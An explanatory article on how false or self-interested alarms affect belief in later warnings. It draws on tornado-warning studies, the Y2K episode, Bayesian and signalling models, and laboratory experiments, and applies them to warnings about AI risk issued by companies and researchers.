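# How using safety alarms as leverage affects belief in later AI warnings

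## What counts as using a safety alarm as leverage?

A safety alarm is a public warning that something may cause serious harm, such as a storm, an epidemic, a terrorist attack or, in recent years, a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system. An alarm protects people only if they believe it and act on it. But it can also help the government or company that issues it get something else it wants, such as a contract, votes, investment or a rule that burdens a competitor. Critics have seen such motives behind the US government's colour-coded terror alerts after the September 2001 attacks, and behind the Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

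The *instrumental use* of an alarm means raising or timing a warning partly to gain something other than protection from the danger. An alarm serves as *leverage* when the warner uses it to make another party concede something in a negotiation. A warning used in either way can still be true and sincerely meant.

The worry is that when someone raises an alarm for gain, listeners notice, trust the source less, and ignore a later true warning from it. In the AI version, the ignored warning comes during a real emergency, when there may be little time to regain trust. The claim is as old as the fable of the boy who cried wolf, which is about instrumental use because the boy did it for his own amusement. But most research on the "cry-wolf effect", a fall in belief or response after false alarms, is about forecasters who made honest mistakes.

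### Scoring a warning

Weather forecasters sort warnings with a two-by-two table:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | All clear |

From the top row they calculate the *false alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) put the false alarm ratio for US tornado warnings at 74% over the preceding five years, so about three warnings in four passed without a tornado. The ratio doesn't count tornadoes that struck without a warning. A weather office could push it close to zero by warning only when a tornado was already on the ground, but people would die in the storms it didn't warn about.

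The table doesn't record motive, but some people consider it when they define a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues asked 804 people in areas with recent tornadoes or tornado warnings what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them mentioned lies. A forecaster would put both kinds of warning in the same cell of the table.

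### Where the chain can break

In the same survey, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of local false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although the official false alarm ratio exceeded 50% in most of the areas. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found no correlation between the false alarm ratio people perceived and the actual ratio in their county. If people can fail to notice how often alarms are false, they can presumably also miss the motive behind an alarm, which is harder to see.

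Listeners may also notice that a speaker gains from being believed and not mind. Everyone knows that dentists earn money from fillings, and most people still believe a dentist who finds a cavity. Even people who doubt a warning may act on it if acting is easy. Someone who doubts a tornado warning may still go down to the basement if it takes only ten minutes. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to report taking protective action, the opposite of what the cry-wolf effect would predict.

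Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with a higher official false alarm ratio were less likely to take protective action, but the ratio people perceived did not predict whether they acted. Behaviour may therefore change without any conscious loss of trust, although Lim and colleagues looked for the same effect of the official ratio and did not find it.

Any one of these steps can change without the others, so it matters which one a study measures. Some studies measure stated trust by asking people how far they trust a source. Others measure belief in a particular warning by asking whether people think this storm or this attack is coming. Fewer measure protective action, meaning what people did. Trainor and colleagues phoned households within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning to ask what they had done, but working that quickly meant a response rate of only 11%. Intentions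 fall between belief and action, since what people expect to do in a future storm is only a guess at their behaviour. A poll in which fewer people say they trust AI companies is evidence of lower stated trust, but it doesn't show whether anyone would ignore an evacuation order.

### Four cases

Whether an alarm is true and whether the warner gains from it are separate questions, and together they give four cases worth keeping apart.

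The simplest kind of false alarm is an honest mistake. In Carnation, a Washington State town below a dam, a siren warning residents to flee blared for more than 40 minutes. According to Nautilus, a crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident. Seven more false alarms followed over four years, and nobody gained anything from them.

The year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, provides examples of the other three. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer could read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, expiry dates and payments, or stop working. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) is an insider's account by Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who ran the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years in the 1990s.

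The danger was real, and people exaggerated it. Thomas blames suppliers and consultants with things to sell, headline seekers, apocalyptic sects, and people who thought only strong language would get repairs started. The last group's aim was protection, so their exaggerated warnings fall outside the definition of instrumental use.

Some suppliers went further and raised a false alarm for gain. They refused to certify equipment as safe for the year 2000, although they knew it had never contained a clock, and so forced their customers to buy upgrades.

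Some true alarms also profited the people who raised them. Y2K consultants charged high fees to look for faults, and they found them. On BP Exploration's oil platforms, they corrected an error that would have caused significant disruption, and the company told them that this discovery alone justified its whole Y2K programme.

A true alarm that brings gain is the hardest of the four to judge, because to the customer it looks just like a false alarm raised for gain. In 1998 the honest consultant and the dishonest supplier gave the same warning and sent the same sort of invoice. The customer could see that both stood to profit, but could not check either warning without paying another expert. A firm that dismissed everyone with something to sell would have avoided paying for a needless upgrade, but would also have left the fault on the oil platform in place. Asking what the warner really wanted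 does not help much, since most warners want both to prevent the harm and to be paid. A better test is whether they would have given the same warning, at the same time and in the same terms, with nothing to gain, though outsiders can seldom find this out.

### Why warnings of catastrophe are seldom clearly false

With tornadoes, time settles whether the warning was right. Warnings of rare catastrophe are different, for two reasons.

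First, a forecast that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening this year has not failed if the disaster doesn't happen, because a quiet year was the likely result. Suppose a listener thinks this warner and a sceptic who puts the chance at 1% are equally likely to be right. A quiet year had a probability of 0.90 on the warner's view and 0.99 on the sceptic's, so the listener's confidence in the warner should fall from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. After ten quiet years, if each year is independent, it should still be about 28%. A perfectly accurate forecaster who issued many such 10% warnings would have a false alarm ratio of around 90%.

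In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, Brenda Mackie compares a proper warning to fire insurance, which is a sensible purchase even if the house doesn't burn down. That is correct, but it protects bad warners as well as good ones. Someone who invents a 10% risk to win a contract is just as hard to refute when nothing happens, so unlikely catastrophes are convenient for anyone who wants to use an alarm for gain.

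The second reason is that people's response to a warning can prevent the event it predicted. If people repair a computer and it doesn't fail, they can't tell whether they prevented a disaster or the warning was a false alarm. Forecasters can still count tornadoes after a warning, because sheltering doesn't stop a tornado.

### What the year-2000 bug cost, and what reviewers made of it

Thomas gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion for worldwide spending on Y2K. The US share was about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion of federal money, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Very little went wrong when the date changed, and nothing resembled the collapse that some people had predicted. Among the failures, Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns and a fault in British pathology software that gave more than 150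 pregnant women wrong results from Down's syndrome screening.

The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, but it also recorded a large forecasting error. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and vehicles, to fail. Tests in late 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, so the earlier estimate was at least two thousand times too high. The committee did not suggest that anyone had inflated it on purpose.

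The main sceptical review, *The Y2K scare* by the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), reached the opposite verdict, arguing that most of the money was wasted and that for most systems it would have been enough to fix faults as they appeared. The best evidence for this is that Italy, whose official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, came through unharmed, as did small businesses and schools that had done little. Quiggin thinks profiteers amplified an existing concern rather than created the scare, and that its deeper cause was lopsided incentives. A manager who skipped the repairs risked blame for any failure, while one who paid for them could always credit them when nothing went wrong.

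Defenders of the spending reply that the unprepared benefited from others' work. The Conversation points to software patches that went out worldwide, and Thomas to cheap automated repair tools that early starters had paid to develop. Italy also made some preparations, spending $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States, according to figures Thomas quotes. This weakens Quiggin's comparison but doesn't refute it, because Italy still got much the same result for half the spending per line. The research firm International Data Corporation took a middle position. It estimated that the United States had wasted $31 billion to $41 billion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Year 2000 Bug Triggers Few Disruptions*. That is 23% to 31% of the firm's own estimate of total US spending, $134 billion.

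Most likely, the faults were real, general collapse was never close, and a substantial part of the spending was unnecessary. How large a part will probably never be known. Quiggin notes that no government seriously evaluated the spending afterwards, and the people who did judge it were mostly defending earlier positions. The committee had spent two years urging action, Thomas had sold repairs, and Quiggin had called the threat overblown in 1999. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin observes in *Y2K* that everyone claimed victory and hardly anyone has changed their mind.

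In January 2024 YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over about Y2K, and 68% called it an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, while 14% called it a serious problem that was managed effectively. Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about such things as climate change. That would be a case of one alarm weakening belief in later ones, but Thomas does not measure how often it happens or whether it changes what anyone does. The poll gives some reason to doubt the effect, since more respondents approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled the problem. Many people evidently think the alarm was overblown but do not hold it against those who raised it.

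### An early statement of the worry about AI

AI safety researchers raised this concern well before AI companies were widely known. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe ways AI could lead to human extinction. In one, people and institutions fail to deal with the danger because they cannot discuss it properly. Critch and Krueger list four possible causes of this breakdown in discussion, starting with alarmism. If too many concerns "on reflection turn out to have been unreasonable", they write, the whole subject could come to seem inflammatory and counterproductive. The other three causes are political polarisation, secrecy about dangerous information, and association with science fiction.

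Critch and Krueger present this as a possibility and offer no data on AI. For the cry-wolf effect, they cite the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote a book on false alarms. The effect they describe doesn't require an ulterior motive, since sincere researchers who worried too often and too loudly could do the same damage. Using alarms as leverage would give listeners another reason to stop listening. Their claim also depends heavily on how warnings are judged "on reflection", and people still disagree about how reasonable the Y2K warnings were after a quarter of a century.

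They also mention the opposite danger, that the fear of crying wolf may suppress true warnings. Some research suggests that climate scientists understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. As a remedy, they suggest tracking whether AI researchers feel able to state their honest views of the risk, to each other and in public, and whether public opinion on it matches expert opinion.

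## Why would a reasonable listener discount a warner who gains from the warning?

A warner who gains from being believed has a reason to sound the alarm even when nothing is wrong, so their alarm is weaker evidence of danger and a reasonable listener gives it less weight. The listener can work out how much less with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

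### A worked example

Suppose a certain danger is real on 5% of the occasions when someone might warn of it. When it is real, any warner sounds the alarm 90% of the time. When it isn't, an honest warner still sounds the alarm 5% of the time by mistake, and a self-interested one does so 50% of the time. If f is the chance of an alarm when there is no danger, Bayes' rule gives

belief after an alarm = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × f)

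Suppose the danger is real on 100 of 2,000 occasions, and an honest warner and a self-interested one each catch 90 of them. On the other 1,900 occasions, the honest warner raises 95 false alarms and the self-interested one raises 950. The honest warner's alarms are therefore true 90 times in 185, or about 49% of the time, while the self-interested warner's are true 90 times in 1,040, or about 9%.

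Usually the listener doesn't know which kind of warner is speaking. If the listener is 80% sure that the warner is honest, the false-alarm rate f is a weighted average of the rates for the two kinds, 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, and an alarm raises the listener's belief in the danger from 5% to about 25%.

Suppose the alarm turns out to be false. A self-interested warner is ten times as likely as an honest one to raise a false alarm, so the listener's confidence that this warner is honest drops from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to about 29% (0.4 to 1). The next alarm then increases the listener's belief in the danger to only about 11%.

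| What the listener thinks of the warner | Chance of an alarm when there is no danger | Belief after an alarm | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| Certainly self-interested | 50% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 80% likely to be honest | 14% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 29% likely to be honest, after one false alarm | 37% | 11% | 0.8% |

The listener can't see motives, so an honest warner who raises one false alarm loses as much trust as a dishonest one. In this example, the listener's odds that the warner is honest nearly double each time the warner stays quiet and nothing happens, and it takes four such occasions to bring the probability of honesty back to 80% after one false alarm. A true alarm doesn't help here, because both kinds of warner sound the alarm equally often when the danger is real.

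The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the gap between 5% and 50%. If self-interested warners raised false alarms on only 10% of quiet occasions, the listener would still be 67% sure that the warner was honest after one false alarm.

### Whether to act

A fall in belief does harm only if it changes what the listener does. The standard rule in weather forecasting is to take protective action when the probability of harm, p, is greater than the cost of protection, C, divided by the loss that protection would prevent, L:

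act if p > C / L

The ratio C / L is the *cost-loss threshold*. Roulston and Smith (2004) calculated it for the fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Each time six villagers respond to an alarm, they each lose an hour's work worth $10, or $60 in total. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The threshold is therefore 10%, and a boy who raised the alarm whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was higher than that might be wrong up to 90% of the time. The villagers stopped coming when about two-thirds of his alarms had been false, which was too soon on this arithmetic. But Roulston and Smith assume that the boy is sincere, and villagers who suspected he was raising alarms for his own amusement had a better reason to stay at home.

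In the worked example, a listener with a threshold of 20% acts on the first alarm, which raises belief to 25%, but ignores the second, which raises it to only 11%. If the second alarm is true, that listener suffers the full loss. A listener with a threshold of 2% acts both times, and would take precautions even without a warner because the starting belief is 5%. The warner helps this listener by allowing them to relax when there is no alarm, since silence lowers belief below 1%.

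The larger the possible loss compared with the cost of protection, the more listeners can distrust a warning and still have reason to act on it. In this example, belief after an alarm can't fall below about 9%, however many false alarms there have been, because even a self-interested warner sounds the alarm more often when the danger is real. This should make people unusually willing to act on warnings of catastrophe from sources they distrust, which also makes such warnings tempting to abuse.

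Suppose the loss from an unprevented disaster is 50 times the loss from taking one protective action, which gives the 2% threshold, and count the smaller loss as one unit. Over 100 occasions, a listener who ignores every alarm loses 250 units on average. A listener who acts on a self-interested warner's alarms loses 77, and one who acts on an honest warner's alarms loses 34. The listener is right to obey even the self-interested warner, but loses 43 more units than with an honest one because of the extra false alarms.

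An AI emergency might not fit this case, because shutting down an AI system that hospitals and banks rely on could be very expensive. That would raise the level of belief needed to justify acting, and a fall in belief from 25% to 11% might then decide whether people act. If lost credibility does harm in an AI emergency, it will probably do the most harm where the response is expensive, since people are likely to take inexpensive precautions even when they have considerable distrust.

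Roulston and Smith also asked whether forecasters should warn less often to keep people's trust. They assumed that people comply less as false alarms become more common. In the simplest version of their model, where protection is very cheap and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the forecaster does best to warn only when the chance of harm reaches about 58%. That is close to the 60% threshold the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. But where confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, holding back warnings cuts expected costs by less than 5%. Roulston and Smith chose their compliance curve for illustration and did not measure it, so their model only weakly supports holding back warnings of rare catastrophes, though it doesn't prove that doing so is useless.

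### Talk that costs nothing

The self-interested warner in the example raises a false alarm on only half of the quiet occasions. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) describes what happens when nothing restrains a speaker. A speaker who wants the same response whatever the truth is, and can say anything without penalty, will always send whichever message works best. A listener who knows this learns nothing from the message and keeps their earlier belief. In the worked example, a warner who sounded the alarm 90% of the time whether or not there was danger would leave the listener's belief at 5%.

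Little also proves that a rational listener's belief, averaged over all the messages that might arrive, must equal the belief they started with. In the example, alarms come 17.8% of the time and raise belief to 25%, while silence lowers it to 0.6%, for a weighted average of 5%. A warner can't raise a rational listener's belief every time, because an alarm can raise belief only if silence lowers it.

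Persuasion therefore needs some check on the speaker. Little lists five: messages that are easier to send when they are true, interests the speaker and listener share, evidence the listener can verify, the speaker's concern for reputation, and the speaker's advance commitment to a rule about what to say.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a speaker can convey to a listener who shares some but not all of the speaker's interests. In the case of a warning, the speaker knows how serious a danger is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the listener chooses how strongly to respond. Both want a stronger response to a greater danger, but the speaker always wants a slightly stronger one than the listener does. As a result, the speaker can credibly convey only broad categories of danger, not exact figures. If the listener took exact figures at face value, the speaker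 would exaggerate them, and if the listener corrected for that, the speaker would exaggerate more.

In a standard version of the model, all levels of danger t from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The listener wants a response equal to t, and the speaker wants a response of t + b, where b is the speaker's bias. With b = 0.1, the speaker can credibly use only two words. "Minor" covers dangers up to 0.3 and "serious" covers everything above, and the listener responds at the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A speaker who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by using the wrong word. With a smaller bias of 0.02, the speaker can use five categories of unequal size, the mildest running from 0 to 0.04 and the most severe from 0.64 to 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the speaker can convey nothing about the danger.

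Warnings can therefore be more exact when the warner's and listener's interests are closer. A biased warner is vaguest about the most severe risks, where a listener would most like to tell a bad accident from a catastrophe. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) finds mistakes in the original proof that such categories exist, but confirms the theorem with a correct proof.

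In this model, a warner can be biased without being greedy. A safety campaigner who is more cautious than the public also wants a stronger response than the public would choose. The people who exaggerated the year-2000 bug to get repairs started had this kind of bias, although they wanted only protection. A listener who knew their aim would have had good reason to discount their warnings too.

### Building a reputation and spending it

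Most warners speak more than once, and what they say today affects whether people believe them tomorrow. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust a speaker whose motives are uncertain. A speaker with bad motives benefits from being accurate for a while, because a good record makes a later lie more effective. The speaker lies once a single successful lie is worth more than continuing to be believed. A clean record on small matters therefore gives only limited reassurance about a large one. But speakers in this model always know the truth, so the first lie that listeners discover reveals the speaker's bad motives.

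*Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to company insiders and financial gurus whose announcements move share prices. Their private information is sometimes wrong, so investors can't be sure whether a bad tip was a lie or an honest mistake. A manipulator can therefore mislead investors repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

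Likewise, in the worked example, a false alarm lowered the listener's confidence to 29% rather than to zero because honest warners also make mistakes 5% of the time. If they made mistakes 25% of the time, it would fall only to 67%. Inventing a danger is easier to get away with when the danger is hard to forecast, and AI risk is very hard to forecast. Benabou and Laroque conclude that markets may need restrictions on insiders' trading to reduce the gain from lying, rather than relying on reputation to deter it.

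Suspicion also changes what honest people are willing to say. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considered an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants, but whom the listener suspects of favouring one answer. Put in terms of alarms, the adviser has evidence that is correct with probability γ and says either "danger" or "no danger". The listener acts, and then everyone sees the truth. A biased adviser always says "danger" when the evidence points that way, and also says it with probability ν when the evidence points to safety. If λ is the listener's confidence at the start that the adviser is unbiased, then after an alarm that proves correct it is

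λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)(γ + (1 − γ)ν))

This is always lower than λ, so sounding the alarm damages the adviser's reputation even when the adviser is right. For example, let λ be 80% and γ be 75%, and let the biased adviser say "danger" every time. A correct alarm lowers the listener's confidence in the adviser to 75% and a false one lowers it to 50%, while "no danger" raises it to 100% whatever happens next. In the earlier worked example, a correct alarm doesn't hurt the adviser's reputation. It does here because the biased adviser says "danger" even when the evidence points the other way, and is sometimes right by luck.

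An honest adviser with bad news must therefore choose between improving the current decision and being believed later. Morris shows that if later decisions matter enough, the listener learns nothing from the adviser now. Critch and Krueger feared that people might keep quiet about real AI risks to avoid seeming alarmist, and Morris's result provides a mechanism by which this could happen.

The result is less worrying for catastrophes than for smaller dangers. In Morris's two-period model, communication breaks down completely only when the present decision is unimportant compared with the next one. An adviser who thinks the present danger could kill everyone has little reason to save their reputation for later. Advisers are most likely to withhold warnings about minor or early problems, although those may be the warnings that would have allowed people to prevent a larger problem. The result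 is less clear with more than two periods, and Morris gives an example in which even an extremely patient honest adviser may be unable to convey anything.

Suspicion also gives biased advisers a reason to lie less often and helps listeners learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice.

The argument also holds only if the suspected bias runs in one direction. If some advisers gain from alarm and others from reassurance, saying "no danger" no longer shows that an adviser is unbiased, and in the simplest case an honest adviser can tell the truth. AI may be closer to this two-sided case, since a company could gain from calling its product dangerously powerful or from calling it safe. But Morris warns that the truth-telling result depends on having only two possible messages. With a finer scale, advisers would move towards the middle to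 avoid looking biased either way.

### Costly signals and warnings against interest

Warners can also back their words with an act that a bluffer would find too hard to copy, which economists call a *costly signal*. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces the idea to two independent sources: Spence's model of workers who use education to show employers their ability, and Zahavi's account of animals that show their health with handicaps such as oversized antlers. Both depend on the signal being easier to send for those who have the quality it advertises, just as a strong deer can carry heavy antlers more easily than a weak one.

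For an alarm, what matters is whether the warner believes it. Suppose a warner gains G from being believed. The act separates sincere warners from bluffers if

cost to a warner who believes the alarm < G < cost to a warner who doesn't

Suppose a hotel owner warns of a hurricane, hoping to persuade the government to pay for a sea wall worth $50,000 to the hotel. Closing the hotel for a week would cost $100,000 in lost bookings if no storm came, but only $10,000 if one did, since most guests would cancel anyway. Closing to support the warning is therefore worthwhile only for an owner who expects the storm. A press release would cost the same whether or not the owner was bluffing, so it wouldn't help a listener judge the warning.

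Large spending does not by itself prove that a warner is sincere. If a sincere warner and a bluffer both expect to gain $10 million from being believed, both will pay $1 million for an advertising campaign. An AI company that delays a product because it calls the product dangerous sends a costly signal if the delay loses it sales, but not if the product wasn't ready. Sobel also points out that costly signals are wasteful, because honest people usually have to spend more to set themselves apart than they would spend if listeners could see the truth.

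A warning against the warner's own interest is stronger evidence, since a liar would have no motive to give it. Suppose a manufacturer will lose sales if people believe its product is dangerous, so it sounds the alarm only 50% of the time when there is danger and 1% of the time when there is none. With the same starting belief of 5%, its alarm raises belief to about 72%, compared with 49% for the honest warner. But its silence is less reassuring, lowering belief only to 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for the honest warner's silence. A listener should therefore give the manufacturer's alarm more weight than an independent expert's, and its reassurance less.

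A warner with no stake may be less persuasive than one who stands to lose if the warning is heeded. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) makes this argument about mediators, who may advise one side in a dispute to concede because its opponent is ready to fight. A neutral mediator who only wants to prevent a war would say this whether or not the opponent was ready to fight. The side hearing it has more reason to believe a mediator who favours it and would prefer it not to concede.

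To use this reasoning, the listener has to know whether the warner gains or loses overall from the warning. A company that warns about its own AI may lose customers who want a safe product, and may attract investors who want a powerful one. A listener who can't tell which effect is larger can't treat the warning as an admission against interest.

### How well the assumptions hold

People in laboratory experiments are more trusting and more honest than the players in these models. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders' messages were more truthful, and receivers relied on them more, than the theory predicted. Chung and Harbaugh found that most of their subjects were somewhat reluctant to lie, and that decision makers only partly discounted biased recommendations. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, found that leaders gave up chances to recommend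 investments that might have profited them, to keep their followers' trust. The experiments agree with the theory that interests reduce trust, but complete distrust of anyone with an interest is a poor prediction of how people behave. None of the experiments involved a warning of catastrophe.

The models of reputation also assume that listeners eventually learn whether the adviser was right, but with AI risk they often don't. A warning that a particular AI model will help criminals break into computers may prove right or wrong within a year or two, but there is no date by which listeners could conclude that a warning about future AI escaping human control was wrong.

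In the worked example, an alarm nobody can check still damages the warner's credibility. A self-interested warner sounds the alarm on 52% of all occasions and an honest one on about 9%, so the alarm itself is evidence of self-interest. A listener who hears one and never learns whether it was true should lower their confidence in the warner's honesty from 80% to about 42%. That warner's next alarm, about some new danger, raises the listener's belief in that danger to only about 13%, close to the 11% it would reach if the first alarm had been proven false.

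How much a listener's confidence in the warner falls depends on how likely they already thought the danger was. Someone who started at 50% instead of 5% would think the unresolved alarm was probably true, and their confidence in the warner would fall only from 80% to 73%. So two reasonable people who start with the same opinion of a company can hear its warning about AI and end up far apart on whether to trust that company.

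Sobel's dishonest speaker tells the truth for a while because a discovered lie would end the chance to tell another. When no clear outcome can expose the lie, the speaker also has less reason to wait. A listener who realises this should assume that false alarms are more common than anyone has been able to show.

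## Do people stop responding after honest false alarms?

Some people do. Experiments usually find at least a small cry-wolf effect, but studies of people who live with tornadoes, floods and hurricanes have found mixed evidence of one. Almost all of this research is about honest mistakes, so it shows how much damage false alarms do when few listeners suspect the warner of an ulterior motive.

### Laboratory experiments

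The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whom Critch and Krueger cite, ran the best-known early experiments on false alarms. He threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. Each cancelled shock lowered their trust in the warnings, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, which summarises Breznitz's 1984 book on the subject.

Breznitz concentrated on physical signs of fear. In a related experiment, Hess and Breznitz used heart rate to measure fear in 96 people as they waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. Their heart rates then showed less fear than the others' did, apparently because finishing the task relaxed them. They still knew the shock was coming, so people can become physically calmer without ceasing to believe a warning. Barnes (2006), in *Public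 Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, reports another criticism, that Breznitz's laboratory left out social context and the media. When a real siren sounds, people can ask the neighbours or turn on the television.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) measured decisions instead of fear, in an experiment that *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes in detail. Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company in winter. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to spend $1,000 of virtual money on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $5,000. Salting therefore made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%, the cost-loss threshold.

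A computer program advised most of the students whether to salt. The most cautious version recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, and the others did so at 20%, 30% or 40%. Every group had 18 freezing nights out of 60, but the number of false alarms differed between groups. Half the students in each group also saw the probability of freezing. LeClerc scored how much the advice changed people's decisions, with a score of 1.00 meaning they decided the same way as students who had no advice.

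| Chance of freezing at which the program recommended salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Influence of advice alone | Influence of advice with the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students with the most cautious program trusted it least and made the worst decisions, which is a cry-wolf effect. But raising the program's threshold from 20% to 30%, the kind of holding back that Roulston and Smith had modelled, lowered its false alarm ratio only from 64% to 60% and made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At 40% the program missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights and on average had no influence, although students said they trusted it as much as any of the others.

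LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor to noncompliance with weather warnings", as Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reported. But even the least cautious program in their experiment was wrong more often than right when it recommended salt, so the results can't show how people would treat a warner who was usually right.

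A more recent online experiment, by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two colleagues (2023), compared false alarms with misses. Participants received ten consecutive seasonal forecasts and had points to spend on protection against an extreme season. According to Nautilus, people whose forecasts were prone to false alarms bought less protection than people with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts were prone to misses bought more, whether or not the forecast contained a warning, because they no longer trusted a forecast of safety. A warner who keeps quiet to avoid false alarms may therefore make people doubt that they are safe when no warning comes, so that they buy protection they don't need.

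### Giving people the probability

Showing students the probability of freezing helped much more than reducing false alarms. Among students whose program used the correct 20% threshold, those who also saw the probability followed the advice more closely. Their decisions had an expected cost of $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for those who saw the advice alone. Always following the advice would have cost $920, so showing the probability closed almost half of the gap. Trust also rose, from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, although that difference could be due to chance.

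Giving a probability likely helps because it changes what counts as a mistake. If a program says only "apply salt" and the night stays mild, the manager has wasted $1,000 on bad advice. If it also says the chance of freezing is 30%, a mild night is what the manager should have expected. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, LeClerc found that people who saw probabilities kept more of their trust when the forecasts were poor. People who saw the worst forecasts first did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

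Giving people probabilities is only a partial remedy, and it may work worst for the rarest dangers. In LeClerc's earlier experiment, salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature. They were evidently unwilling to pay for protection against something unlikely, even though the possible loss justified it. People would presumably find a 2% chance of catastrophe even harder to take seriously. LeClerc suggests telling people how many times more likely than usual the event is, but warns that this can make them too cautious.

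The listener also needs a reason to believe the number. A weather service can show that the temperature fell below freezing on about 30% of the nights for which it gave a 30% chance. Someone warning of an event that has never happened has no such record. If that person also gains from a strong response, Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that an exact figure will influence the listener no more than a word like "serious".

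### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide the most real-world evidence, because the US National Weather Service, which issues them, records how each one turned out.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas. They controlled for other factors, such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning, and the effect persisted when they calculated the ratio over different periods and areas of different sizes.

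Simmons and Sutter also found that the harm from false alarms was about equal to the benefit of longer advance warning. The weather service therefore could not expect to save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes. This is the strongest evidence that honest false alarms can lead to deaths, but it is indirect, because they counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Some other difference between the areas may explain part of the result.

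Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, looked for the steps that lead from errors to ignored warnings. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the weather service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take protective action in a hypothetical tornado warning. When the researchers matched the answers to official records, they found that people's actual experience of errors partly explained how accurate they thought the system was. These findings support each step of the cry-wolf explanation, but the survey measured only what people said they would do. People who already distrust the weather service may also be quicker to notice its mistakes, so distrust could cause people to perceive more errors rather than result from it.

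Trainor and colleagues conducted 804 interviews after 17 weather events, mostly tornadoes, asking people what they had actually done. They compared the answers with each county's official false alarm ratio over about three years. In their statistical model, a ratio 10 percentage points higher went with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing. Households with no emergency plan had 54% lower odds of taking any action than households with one, a difference as large as that associated with a 38-point rise in the false alarm ratio.

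They described this as the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behaviour, and urged considerable caution in interpreting it. The perceived false alarm ratio did not predict behaviour at all, though it would be expected to predict it better than the official ratio if false alarms made people consciously distrust warnings. Perhaps people in these counties saw that their neighbours didn't go to the basement for a siren and did the same, without ever thinking of the warnings as false.

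Lim and colleagues also compared both ratios with behaviour, in four online surveys in 2016, and found nearly the opposite. On average, respondents put the local false alarm ratio at 39%, while the official figure for their counties was about 87%. Neither the official ratio nor the number of warnings their county had received predicted whether people had taken protective action.

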